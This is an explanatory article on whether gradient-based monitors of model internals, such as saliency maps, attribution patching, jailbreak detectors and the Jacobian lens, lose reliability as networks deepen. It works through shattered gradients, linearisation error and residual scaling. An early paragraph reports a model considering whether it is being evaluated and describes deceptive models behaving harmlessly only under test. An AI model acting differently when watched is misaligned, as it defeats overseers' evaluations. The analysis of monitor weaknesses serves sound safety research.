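# Does gradient-based monitoring of model internals degrade as networks deepen?

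## What does a gradient-based monitor read, and what could depth do to it?

A gradient-based monitor judges what a neural network is doing from derivatives of the network's outputs, which measure how much an output would change if an input, an internal value or a weight changed slightly. Researchers use these monitors to find which words in a prompt drove an answer, locate the components behind a behaviour, flag prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards, and translate a model's internal state into words. Some monitors compute the derivatives while the model runs, and others compute them once beforehand and use them to build a readout.

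Depth, the number of layers in a network, is a concern because each of these derivatives is a product with one factor per layer crossed. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that in deep networks of the simplest design, the derivatives come to resemble random noise. If the same happened in large language models, monitors that rely on derivatives would get worse as the models got deeper.

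People look inside models because behaviour in tests has become a weaker guide to behaviour in use. 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of the properties that make such systems monitorable as weakening. A deceptive model that recognises a test could look harmless during it and act differently in use, so Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to model internals.

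### The forward pass, the backward pass and the chain rule

A neural network is a stack of layers. In the basic design, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The outputs are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. Running an input through the layers from first to last is called the forward pass.

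Every layer also has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output values with respect to its input values. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the final output y with respect to the input x as the product of these matrices, one for each of the L layers:

∂y/∂x = J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_1

The backward pass computes this product starting from the output end. When y is a single number, J_L is a single row, and multiplying a row by the next Jacobian gives another row, so each step takes little computation however many layers there are. The row after each multiplication is the gradient of y with respect to the activations at that point, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network.

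A small example is a network with two inputs and three layers. The first two layers use the rectifier, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The forward pass runs down this table, and the backward pass runs up its last column.

| Stage | Weights, row by row | Before the rectifier | Activations | Gradient of the output |
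|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Layer 1 | (1, 1) and (2, −1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Layer 2 | (1, −2) and (1, 1) | (−3, 6) | (0, 6) | (4, 1) |
| Layer 3 | (4, 1) | – | 6 | 1 |

In layer 2 the rectifier sets the first unit to zero, so the first row of that layer's Jacobian is (0, 0) and the second is (1, 1). Multiplying (4, 1) by this matrix gives (1, 1). Both units in layer 1 are active, so that layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix, and multiplying (1, 1) by it gives (3, 0).

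So raising the first input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, while a small change to the second input has no effect, because its two routes through layer 1 cancel. But raising the second input from 1 to 3 raises the output from 6 to 18, because the silent unit in layer 2 switches on once that input passes 2. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of any change that stops short of that point, but it misses this larger one.

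### Which derivative each monitor takes

The oldest family of methods differentiates the output with respect to the input. A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to show how much it affected the output. In the simplest version, the score is the size of ∂y/∂x. In the example, the scores are 3 and 0. Computing a saliency map requires the whole chain of Jacobians, from the last layer to the first.

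A second approach stops the backward pass partway and uses the gradient with respect to internal activations. Its purpose is to imitate a slower experiment, activation patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out both. The experimenter runs the model on two matched inputs that differ in one controlled way, say a swapped name, and picks a score M to watch, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Some component has activation a in one run and a + δ in the other. Activation patching replaces a with a + δ, holds the rest of the input fixed, and measures

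M(a + δ) − M(a)

This is the true effect of the replacement, but each component needs its own run, and the cost grows in step with the number of components. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity as

∇M · δ

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to a. Since one backward pass supplies ∇M for all components together, the estimate for each costs only a multiplication.

The three-layer network shows how this shortcut can give a wrong answer. If the two runs use the inputs (2, 1) and (2, 3), the layer 1 activations are (3, 3) and (5, 1), respectively. Patching only the first unit, from 3 to 5, moves the output from 6 to 8, and the gradient correctly predicts this change as 1 × 2 = +2. Patching only the second unit, from 3 to 1, also moves the output from 6 to 8, but the gradient predicts a change of 1 × (−2) = −2, which has the right size but the wrong sign.

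Some detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) differentiate with respect to the weights instead. GradSafe, for example, compares the weight gradients that a prompt produces with those of known unsafe prompts. By the chain rule, as Balduzzi and colleagues write it, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the derivative with respect to the unit that the weight feeds (the activation gradient), times the derivative of that unit with respect to the weight. In a layer like those above, when the receiving unit is active, the last factor is the activation that the weight multiplies. The weight from the first unit of layer 1 to the second unit of layer 2, for example, has gradient 1 × 3 = 3. Any problem in the activation gradients therefore also affects the weight gradients, but weight gradients also contain ordinary activations, which a detector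 may be able to use even when the other factor has become noise.

The Jacobian lens uses derivatives but needs no backward pass at run time. It applies to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, each word position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the Jacobian from a given layer's residual stream to the last layer's and average it over word positions and 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix turns any activation at that layer into a ranked list of words. They argue that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the effects of the current context, and that averaging isolates the general disposition. As *U-Space* (2026) points out, the matrix is specific to a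 model version but not to a task, so the backward passes need to be run only once for each version. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the lens to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Any effect of depth on single-prompt gradients reaches this monitor only through the average.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is negated. Unlike a gradient-based monitor, it needs only the model's forward pass, so there is no chain of Jacobians for depth to degrade. But it provides weaker evidence than a gradient, which at least concerns influence on the output, because a probe can detect information that later layers don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety,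 cautions researchers about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

### Four different failures

People who complain of noisy or unreliable gradients may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

The most familiar problem with depth is that it can change the size of the gradient. If every layer shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 0.003% of it is left after 100 layers; if every layer enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold. These vanishing and exploding gradients long held back the training of deep networks. Rescaling fixes them, and Balduzzi and colleagues regard the problem as largely overcome, thanks to well-chosen starting weights and batch normalisation, which resets each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. Many monitors were only slightly affected anyway, because multiplying a whole saliency map by one constant doesn't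 change the ranking of the pixels. The problem matters more when a monitor compares components in different layers, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by a different constant.

Shattering is the loss of correlation between a network's gradients at different inputs as depth grows. It can happen even when the size of the gradients stays steady. Balduzzi and colleagues isolated it in small, untrained networks with random weights, 200 rectifier units per layer, and a single number as input and output. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifts like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs are almost uncorrelated. Their theorem shows that the correlation halves with every layer. If an image network's gradients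 were shattered like this, an imperceptible change to the image would completely change its saliency map.

Rescaling the gradients cannot help with this, for a reason visible in the definition. The correlation between the gradients ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ at two inputs, averaged over random weights, is

E[∇ᵢ∇ⱼ] / √(E[∇ᵢ²] · E[∇ⱼ²])

and any constant that multiplies all the gradients appears both above and below the line and cancels. The same authors work out a case with skip connections, paths that add a layer's input to its output. Multiplying each layer's result by 1/√2 holds the size of the gradient constant, while the correlation goes on falling as (3/4)^L. What does slow the decay is batch normalisation together with shrinking each layer's own contribution relative to the skip path. But that alters the function the network computes. It is a decision for whoever designs and trains the network, and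 somebody monitoring a finished model cannot make it after the fact. All of this analysis concerns networks before training, which the authors expect to reduce shattering.

Saliency maps are also subject to seed noise, meaning that two networks trained the same way from different random initializations may be equally accurate but give different maps for the same image. Each gradient can still correctly describe its own network. The variation is noise for a scientist using the maps to learn which features of the data matter, but for an operator monitoring one deployed model, it may reflect a real property of that model. Rescaling doesn't affect this variation. Averaging the maps of several networks reduces it, but the averaged map doesn't describe any particular network.

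The last failure is the one in the worked example: the gradient is exact, and it predicts a finite change badly. The name for the gap is linearisation error. Zhang and Wang expand it as

[M(a + δ) − M(a)] − ∇M · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes, and Φ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the step. The expansion assumes smooth functions, a fair assumption for most components of current transformers. In the rectifier network above, H is zero wherever it exists, and the whole error came from a unit switching on between the two runs. Either way no common factor will fix it: the two predictions were +2 and −2, the two true effects were both +2, and one multiplier cannot correct the second without ruining the first.

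Shattering and linearisation error are easy to confuse because shattering causes linearisation error. The true effect of a finite change equals the gradient averaged along the straight path from a to a + δ, multiplied by δ. If the gradients along that path are unrelated, the gradient at the starting point is a poor estimate of their average. But linearisation error also has other causes, since the gradient estimate had the wrong sign even in a three-layer network, which is far too shallow for much shattering. Inaccurate attribution patching alone is therefore not evidence that a model's gradients have shattered.

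### Depth of the network, or distance to the output?

In the theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues, L is the number of layers between a unit and the output. L equals the depth of the whole network only for a monitor that differentiates back to the input, as a saliency map does. For an activation at layer 50 of a 60-layer model, L is 10.

In the small network, when the whole of layer 2 is patched from (0, 6) to (3, 6), the gradient predicts a rise of 4 × 3 = 12, which is exactly right because only a linear layer follows. When the whole of layer 1 is patched from (3, 3) to (5, 1), the true effect is the same, but the gradient predicts zero. Measurements on language models also suggest that the error comes from the layers after the patch. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was between 2 and 66 times that of the patched component alone, with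 almost no correlation between the two. This doesn't show that every extra layer adds error, though, because much of the downstream path in a transformer consists of additions to the residual stream, which are linear and add no curvature of their own.

Results from the Jacobian lens are similarly ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues report noisy, largely uninterpretable readouts in roughly the first third of the layers, those farthest from the output. This could be because of that distance or because early layers hold little that corresponds to a word.

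How much a deeper model lengthens the chain depends on where the monitor is attached. *U-Space* places its readout two-thirds of the way up, at layer 27 of 40, layer 40 of 60 and layer 42 of 64 in its three models, which leaves 13, 20 and 22 layers before the output. If the readout were always ten layers from the output, the distance would be the same in all three, and total depth could affect the monitor only indirectly, by changing what those last ten layers learned in training. Among released models, the deeper ones are usually wider too and often differ in their training data, so comparing a small model with a large one measures the effect of size rather than depth alone. Isolating the effect of depth requires an experiment that changes only the number of layers.

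## Why do gradients lose structure in deep networks without skip connections?

In a network without skip connections, any shrinkage or growth of the gradient compounds from layer to layer. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues consider a ten-layer image network whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. They calculate that a gradient travelling back from the tenth layer to the second would be about 17,000 times smaller than it should be.

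Their remedy, He initialisation, sets the variance of the starting weights, Var(w). Suppose each layer has N units and a rectifier lets half of them through. The average squared gradient is then multiplied by ½ · N · Var(w) at each layer. Setting this factor to 1 gives a variance of 2/N. A 30-layer network learned with these weights but stalled completely under an older rule that gave half the variance.

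He initialisation keeps gradient size steady only on average. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proved that the fluctuations around that average grow exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. The sum is a harmless 0.12 for 24 layers of 200 units, but it is 5 for 50 layers of ten units, and gradients then vary wildly. So a deep network can still have gradients of a sensible size if it is wide enough.

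### From a random walk to white noise

Balduzzi and colleagues looked for other problems in such networks. The structure of ordinary gradients is hard to see because they have a huge number of components, depend on the training objective and are usually averaged over many examples. The researchers therefore used a test network with a single number as input and output, so that a simple plot could show how the gradient varies from one input to the next.

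In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on when the input x passes that unit's threshold. The gradient at x is the sum of the random output weights of all the units that are on. Moving x to the right adds one random weight at a time, so the gradient follows a random walk. Neighbouring inputs have similar gradients because their sums share nearly all their terms. As the number of units grows, the walk converges to Brownian motion, which is why the plotted gradient resembles brown noise.

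Balduzzi and colleagues confirmed that gradients become more like white noise in deeper networks by measuring their autocorrelation, which is how similar the gradients are at inputs a given distance apart. Averaged over 20 runs, the autocorrelation function quickly approached that of white noise as they added layers. The 24-layer network also used mean-centring, one of the two operations in batch normalisation, and this affects the result.

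### Why the correlation halves

Their Theorem 1 explains the decay by counting active units. Take one unit, and let g and g′ be the gradients of the output with respect to it at two different inputs. The chain rule writes each as a sum over the N units of the next layer:

g = Σₖ wₖ aₖ gₖ  and  g′ = Σₖ wₖ a′ₖ g′ₖ

Here wₖ is the weight leading to unit k, aₖ is 1 if that unit is active at the first input and 0 if not, and gₖ is the gradient with respect to unit k. The primed symbols refer to the second input. The weights are the same in both sums.

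The weights are independent and average to zero, so products of two different weights average to zero when g is squared or multiplied by g′. Only the terms with wₖ² remain, and each wₖ² averages 2/N under He initialisation.

The theorem assumes that the two inputs are "typical datapoints": half the units in each layer are active for each input, and a quarter are active for both. These are the proportions that independent coin flips would give. The average squared gradient then has N/2 surviving terms, and the covariance, the average of g · g′, has N/4:

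E[g²] = (N/2) · (2/N) · E[gₖ²] = E[gₖ²]

E[g g′] = (N/4) · (2/N) · E[gₖ g′ₖ] = ½ · E[gₖ g′ₖ]

Each layer therefore preserves the variance and halves the covariance. Both gradients are 1 at the output, so after L layers the variance is still 1 and the covariance is 1/2^L. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is also 1/2^L.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove the same thing by following paths through the network. A path contributes to the gradient only if every unit along it is active. Each layer halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other input, so after L layers the two gradients have a fraction 1/2^L of their paths in common. At 24 layers, they share about one path in 17 million, and the rest carry unrelated random weights.

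The proof averages over the weights while holding the pattern of active units fixed, although the weights determine which units are active. Hanin calls the paper's results "interesting heuristic computations". Balduzzi and colleagues expect the exponential decay to survive changes to the setup, but not the exact quantities.

### Which pairs of inputs are typical?

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, and whether this holds depends on normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues counted active units in 100 random networks. The proportion active for both inputs averaged a quarter with batch normalisation, but without it the proportion rose with depth, and by layer 50 units tended to be either on for every input or off for every input. A unit that never switches is effectively linear, and a linear network has the same gradient for every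 input.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, give formulas that cover this case for very wide networks. If the activations entering a layer have a cosine similarity of ρ at the two inputs, the layer multiplies the covariance of the gradients by

(π − arccos ρ) / π

This is ½ when ρ is 0, as in Theorem 1, and rises to 1 as the activations become identical, which they do without normalisation. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) describes three regimes for random starting weights. In the ordered regime the activations of any two inputs converge exponentially fast, in the chaotic regime they stay apart, and on the boundary between the two regimes they converge at a slower, polynomial rate. *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes that He initialisation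 lies exactly on this boundary for rectifiers.

The table compares the theorem with what these formulas give for two inputs that start at right angles in a network without normalisation.

| Layers to the output (L) | Correlation for typical pairs, 1/2^L | Correlation without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.034 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.0055 |
| 50 | 0.0000000000000009 | 0.0009 |

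The correlation between gradients at different inputs becomes small with or without normalisation, but without normalisation it falls as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. It stays higher for inputs that are similar to begin with. In deep plain networks, gradients therefore shatter exponentially only if something, such as batch normalisation, stops the activations from converging.

But batch normalisation breaks the other part of Theorem 1, the constant variance. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) showed that it makes gradients explode in plain networks regardless of the initial weights. *MimicNorm* (2020) puts the growth factor at 1/(1 − 1/π), or about 1.47 per layer. No network therefore fits both parts of the theorem exactly. Growth common to all inputs cancels out of the correlation, so the correlation should still decay rapidly,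 though perhaps not at a rate of exactly one half.

Leaving out normalisation doesn't make monitoring work, because a very deep network then barely distinguishes its inputs. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) shows that, for a close relative of the rectifier, the angle between any two signals shrinks towards zero with depth, until the output depends on little more than the length of the input vector. Similarly, Hayou and colleagues found that, on the boundary between the regimes, the similarity between weight gradients tends to the same nonzero constant for every pair of different inputs. A detector that compared prompts by their weight gradients would therefore be useless even without noise, because it would find all pairs about equally alike.

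Neighbouring inputs matter most for a saliency map, but Theorem 1 doesn't describe them, because two almost identical images share far more than a quarter of their active units in the early layers. The evidence that their gradients also decorrelate comes from the grid experiment. Plots of which units are active at which inputs suggest how this happens. In a deep plain network with batch normalisation, a unit switches on and off across consecutive inputs instead of staying on over a long run of them, so neighbouring inputs end up looking unrelated.

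### Which monitors need gradients to agree?

None of this makes the gradient at a single input wrong: it still correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change.

A rectifier network is exactly linear within each of many regions of its input space, so the gradient exactly predicts the effect of any input change that stays within one region. The gradient jumps at the boundaries, where a unit switches on or off. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from random inputs to the nearest boundary in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The distance was between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the total number of units, which is 0.002 to 0.008 for three layers of 64 units. The gradient can remain a good guide well beyond this distance, since crossing one boundary switches one unit among many, but in a shattered network it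 soon becomes unreliable.

Gradients therefore don't have to agree between inputs for a saliency map that only measures how sensitive the output is at one exact input. They do have to agree if people use the map to explain why the network responds to similar images. Attribution patching always requires this agreement, because it predicts the effect of a finite change.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives formulas for two popular refinements of saliency maps that combine gradients from several inputs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, each multiplied by the step taken. With enough steps the sum approaches the exact integral, but the more the gradients vary, the finer the steps have to be. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly perturbed copies of the input, and the same review recommends it as a remedy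 for shattering. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that averaging in effect replaces the network's function with a smoothed version. An operator who wants to know what the deployed network would do at this input therefore gets the gradient of a smoother function instead.

The Jacobian lens also relies on gradients from different prompts agreeing. If 1,000 gradients of equal size are unrelated, their average is only about 3% of that size. Balduzzi and colleagues observed this kind of cancellation in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average gradient over a batch of images shrank with depth relative to the spread of the individual gradients, and it shrank much faster in plain networks than in those with skip connections.

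Detectors that compare weight gradients across prompts may be less vulnerable to depth than they look, because the layers nearest the output can supply most of the similarity between those gradients. Huang and colleagues write the similarity of two inputs' weight gradients as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the similarity of the activations entering that layer, multiplied by one factor for every layer from there to the output. If all these factors are ½ and the activations are equally similar throughout, the last layer's activation similarity is multiplied by ½, the previous layer's by ¼, and so on. The last five layers then supply about 97% of the total, however deep the network is. A detector that reads only those layers would lose little if more layers were added below them.

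Speckle in a single saliency map is not evidence of shattered gradients, although *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) attributes the "white noise" look of saliency maps to them. Theorem 1 compares the gradient of one unit at two inputs, whereas a speckled map shows the gradients of many pixels at one input. In a fully connected network with random weights, the gradients of two different pixels are uncorrelated even with a single hidden layer, because no path from one pixel is also a path from the other. A better test for shattering is to change the image imperceptibly and see whether the map changes.

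Agreement between nearby gradients doesn't guarantee a useful map either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes shattering from saturation, where the output has levelled off. Its example amounts to the function 1 − e^(−5x), where raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. The gradients around that point are smooth and nearly equal, but they all make the feature look irrelevant.

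### Does training undo the shattering?

This theory describes untrained networks, but monitoring is used on trained ones. Later work suggests that training does change gradient structure, as Balduzzi and colleagues expected, but that work measures related quantities rather than the correlation in Theorem 1.

One indication comes from Hayou and colleagues, who trained 300-layer plain networks on handwritten digits in two ways. Ordinary training succeeded if the starting weights lay on the boundary between the regimes. A linearised version, which keeps using the weight gradients computed at the start of training, did no better than guessing. So the very deep networks' initial gradients were not good enough to learn from, and ordinary training must have moved away from them.

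Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, come closest to measuring this loss of structure directly. They trained plain convolutional networks of 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40 layers on CIFAR-10, keeping the width factor fixed. At the end of training, they drew 100 pairs of batches of 128 images and computed the cosine similarity between the weight gradients of each pair. In deeper networks, the lowest similarities were more negative and the values spread more widely around zero.

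After 200 passes through the data, depth still affects how gradients relate to each other, but not in the way shattering predicts. Shattering would gather the similarities more tightly around zero, whereas in the trained networks they gathered less tightly. Sankararaman and colleagues cite Balduzzi and colleagues for the claim that gradients become "increasingly negatively correlated with depth", but the correlation in Theorem 1 is positive and falls to zero. Sankararaman and colleagues also measure the gradient of the training error with respect to the weights, averaged over a batch, which depends on which images the network still gets wrong. A monitor usually differentiates an output at a single input.

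Hanin and Rolnick tracked the boundaries where gradients jump and found that training hardly changed how many there were. Along a line through the input space, the number of boundaries stayed close to the number of units in the network, dipping early in training and then recovering. The networks reached 95–98% accuracy, and the plots cover 20 passes through the data.

Longer training seems to matter. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that the boundaries migrate in the last phase of training, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the result as a drop in the number of regions near the data points. According to *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), complexity first concentrates around the training examples while the network fits them, then moves away after the training error reaches zero, leaving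 a smoother function near the examples. If so, Hanin and Rolnick may have stopped training too early to see this. A smoother function near the data should mean steadier gradients for ordinary inputs, but this is less certain for the unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, that a safety monitor is meant to catch. Counting boundaries is also an indirect measure, because it doesn't capture how much the gradient changes at each one.

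Networks with the most severely shattered gradients may never be monitored in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues trained plain rectifier networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell steadily with depth until the deepest networks did worse than a linear model, which gets 40%. When they initialized equally deep plain networks to be exactly linear, so that the gradients began unshattered, the networks performed about as well as ones with skip connections. This suggests that severe shattering at the start of training prevents a network from learning much, which makes it unlikely to be deployed.

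## How far do skip connections and rescaling prevent this?

Skip connections alone slow the loss of correlation between gradients, but the loss remains exponential. The loss is much slower if each layer's contribution is also small compared with the signal the skip connection carries.

A network made of layers with skip connections is called a residual network. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed a simple kind in which each layer computes

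x_l = x_(l−1) + W · φ(x_(l−1))

Here φ is the rectifier and W is a matrix of random weights with the variance used in He initialisation. The second term is the layer's residual branch. Practical residual networks usually have two weight matrices per branch, but this does not essentially change the analysis.

### Skip connections alone

In the backward pass, the gradient on the input side of a layer is the sum of two parts. One part comes straight through the skip connection unchanged. The other comes through the branch, which acts like a layer of a plain network: by Theorem 1, it preserves the variance and halves the covariance between the gradients at two typical inputs. Products of a skip part and a branch part average to zero, because the branch weights do. Crossing one layer therefore changes the variance V and the covariance C as follows:

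V → V + V = 2V

C → C + ½C = (3/2)C

After L layers, the variance is 2^L, the covariance is (3/2)^L and the correlation is (3/4)^L (the paper's Theorem 2). The correlation halves about every 2.4 layers instead of every layer, but it still falls to 0.001 after 24 layers. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) cites a similar figure for training, where skip connections alone roughly double the depth at which a network can still learn.

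The growing variance is a separate problem. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, also found that activation gradients grow exponentially in residual rectifier networks, but that weight gradients are about the same size in every layer, because activations grow in the forward pass as fast as gradients grow in the backward pass, and a weight gradient is the product of the two. The growth would therefore distort comparisons between layers if they used activation gradients, but not if they used weight gradients.

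Dividing each layer's output by √2 stops this growth but not the loss of correlation. When De and Smith tried it on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.4% with 16 layers and 88.9% with 100, and a 1,000-layer network did not learn. With batch normalisation instead, the same depths reached 93.5%, 94.7% and 94.6%. A steady gradient size is therefore not enough to train very deep networks well.

Still, 88.9% is high for a network whose gradients should be almost uncorrelated, and Theorem 2 may overstate the shattering. It covers networks without batch normalisation but still assumes that only a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. In plain networks, that proportion held on average only with batch normalisation. The formulas of Huang and colleagues do not fix the proportion. When applied to residual branches at full strength, they give a correlation of about 0.03 after 24 layers for inputs that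 start at right angles, which is about 30 times the theorem's figure.

### Batch normalisation and the branch scale β

In the usual design, batch normalisation acts on the input to each branch and leaves the skip path alone. Every branch then adds about one unit of variance to the running signal, which has a variance of about l by layer l. To bring the branch's input back to unit variance, batch normalisation must divide it by √l. The deeper the layer, the less its branch matters relative to the skip path, and the factors for crossing layer l become

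V → V · (1 + 1/l)

C → C · (1 + 1/(2l))

Multiplying these over all the layers gives a variance of L and a covariance that grows roughly as √L, so the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L.

A designer can shrink the branches further by multiplying each by a constant β. The idea comes from *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016), which describes very wide image networks that "died" early in training and produced only zeros. Lower learning rates didn't help, but scaling the branches by between 0.1 and 0.3 did. With this constant, the factors are

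V → V · (1 + β² / (β²(l−1) + 1))

C → C · (1 + ½ · β² / (β²(l−1) + 1))

and the final variance is β²(L−1) + 1. Theorem 3 gives the correlation as approximately 1/(β√L).

For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.7 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the short formula instead gives 1.0, and for shallower networks it gives impossible correlations above 1, because it holds only when β²L is large. Multiplying out the exact factors gives 0.113 and 0.709. A better approximation is 1/√(β²(L−1) + 1), which gives 0.10 and 0.71.

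De and Smith derived the same linear growth in the forward signal and confirmed it in untrained networks. They then removed batch normalisation and multiplied each branch by a learnable number that started at 1/√d, where d is the number of residual blocks (a block is one branch with its skip connection). Networks of 100 and 1,000 layers both reached 94.2% accuracy. When the number started at 1, neither network learned anything. Scaling down the branches, rather than normalisation itself, seems to make very deep residual networks trainable.

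This explains why batch normalisation speeds up shattering in plain networks but slows it in residual ones. In residual networks, it also weakens the residual branches, so most of the gradient passes through the skip connections instead.

### Residual networks as many short paths

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes a residual network as a collection of paths from input to output. At each block, a path either crosses the residual branch or skips it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths. Most paths cross about half the branches. In a trained 110-layer network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths crossed between 19 and 35 branches.

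Veit and colleagues then measured how much gradient travels along paths of each length. They picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient through the branches of those blocks and the skip connections of all the others, and recorded its size at the input. The size fell roughly exponentially with k. After allowing for the number of paths of each length, nearly all the gradient came from paths crossing 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, so that mostly short paths were active. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

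The short-paths account also predicts slower shattering, because gradients lose their correlation only when they cross a branch. In the model of Balduzzi and colleagues, each branch halves a path's covariance, so a path that crosses k branches keeps ½^k of it. The correlation for the whole network is the average of ½^k over all paths, with each path weighted by its share of the variance. In a 100-layer residual network without normalisation, all paths have equal weight and the average path crosses 50 branches. Batch normalisation lowers the weighted average number of branches crossed to about 4, and setting β to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.7.

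The path measurements support only part of this explanation. They show that short paths dominate in a trained network, but they concern the size of the gradient along a path, not whether gradients at different inputs agree. Five to 17 branches is also well above the model's average of 4, although the two networks differ too much for a close comparison.

Everett found in *Transforming Rank* (2026) that a smaller β shifts an untrained network's input-output Jacobian towards paths that cross fewer branches. The drawback, Everett argues, is that the network then behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one whose layers build on each other. Many frontier language models keep β = 1, which Everett suggests may be because stronger branches perform better.

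### Correlation that does not fall with depth

The cost is clearest in a design where the correlation stops depending on depth. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, introduced layers with learned gates that control how much of the signal passes through unchanged, and trained networks with hundreds of layers. Balduzzi and colleagues replaced the gates with two fixed numbers:

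x_l = γ₁ · x_(l−1) + γ₂ · W · φ(x_(l−1)), with γ₁² + γ₂² = 1

Each layer now multiplies the variance by γ₁² + γ₂² = 1 and the covariance by γ₁² + ½γ₂² = 1 − ½γ₂². If γ₂² = 1/L, the correlation after L layers is (1 − 1/(2L))^L, which approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61, as the network gets deeper. However, each layer also changes its input less as layers are added, until it almost copies it.

*Stable ResNet* (2020) arrives at the same scale for a different reason. It proves that gradients in a residual network stay bounded at any depth only if the sum of the squared branch scales is bounded, and multiplying every branch by 1/√L meets this condition. With that scale, the formulas of Huang and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.63 for inputs that start at right angles. This is close to the highway result and doesn't require the assumption about active units.

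The table compares the designs at equal depth, using the exact products and assuming typical pairs of inputs throughout.

| Network | Gradient variance, 100 layers | Correlation, 10 layers | Correlation, 50 layers | Correlation, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.00098 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no normalisation | 10³⁰ | 0.056 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, each layer divided by √2 | 1 | 0.056 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
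| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Highway, γ₂² = 1/L | 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A fixed β of 0.1 does better than the highway scaling up to about 170 layers. It does worse in deeper networks, and its correlation is 0.30 at 1,000 layers.

### Tests on real images

Balduzzi and colleagues first checked these predictions on the small network with one input and one output. At 50 layers, gradients at neighbouring inputs were still somewhat correlated in the residual version, unlike in the plain version. With β-rescaling, even the 50-layer gradients resembled the brown noise of a shallow network.

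The researchers then tested their convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10. Both the plain and residual networks used batch normalisation, and the residual networks had a skip connection around every two convolutional layers. For a batch of 256 images, the researchers computed the covariance between the gradients at every pair of images. They sorted the images into ten groups with similar gradients in the two-layer network and kept the same order for the deeper networks. The groups were visible in both two-layer networks. They quickly disappeared as layers were added to the plain network, but were still apparent at 50 layers in the residual network with β = 0.1.

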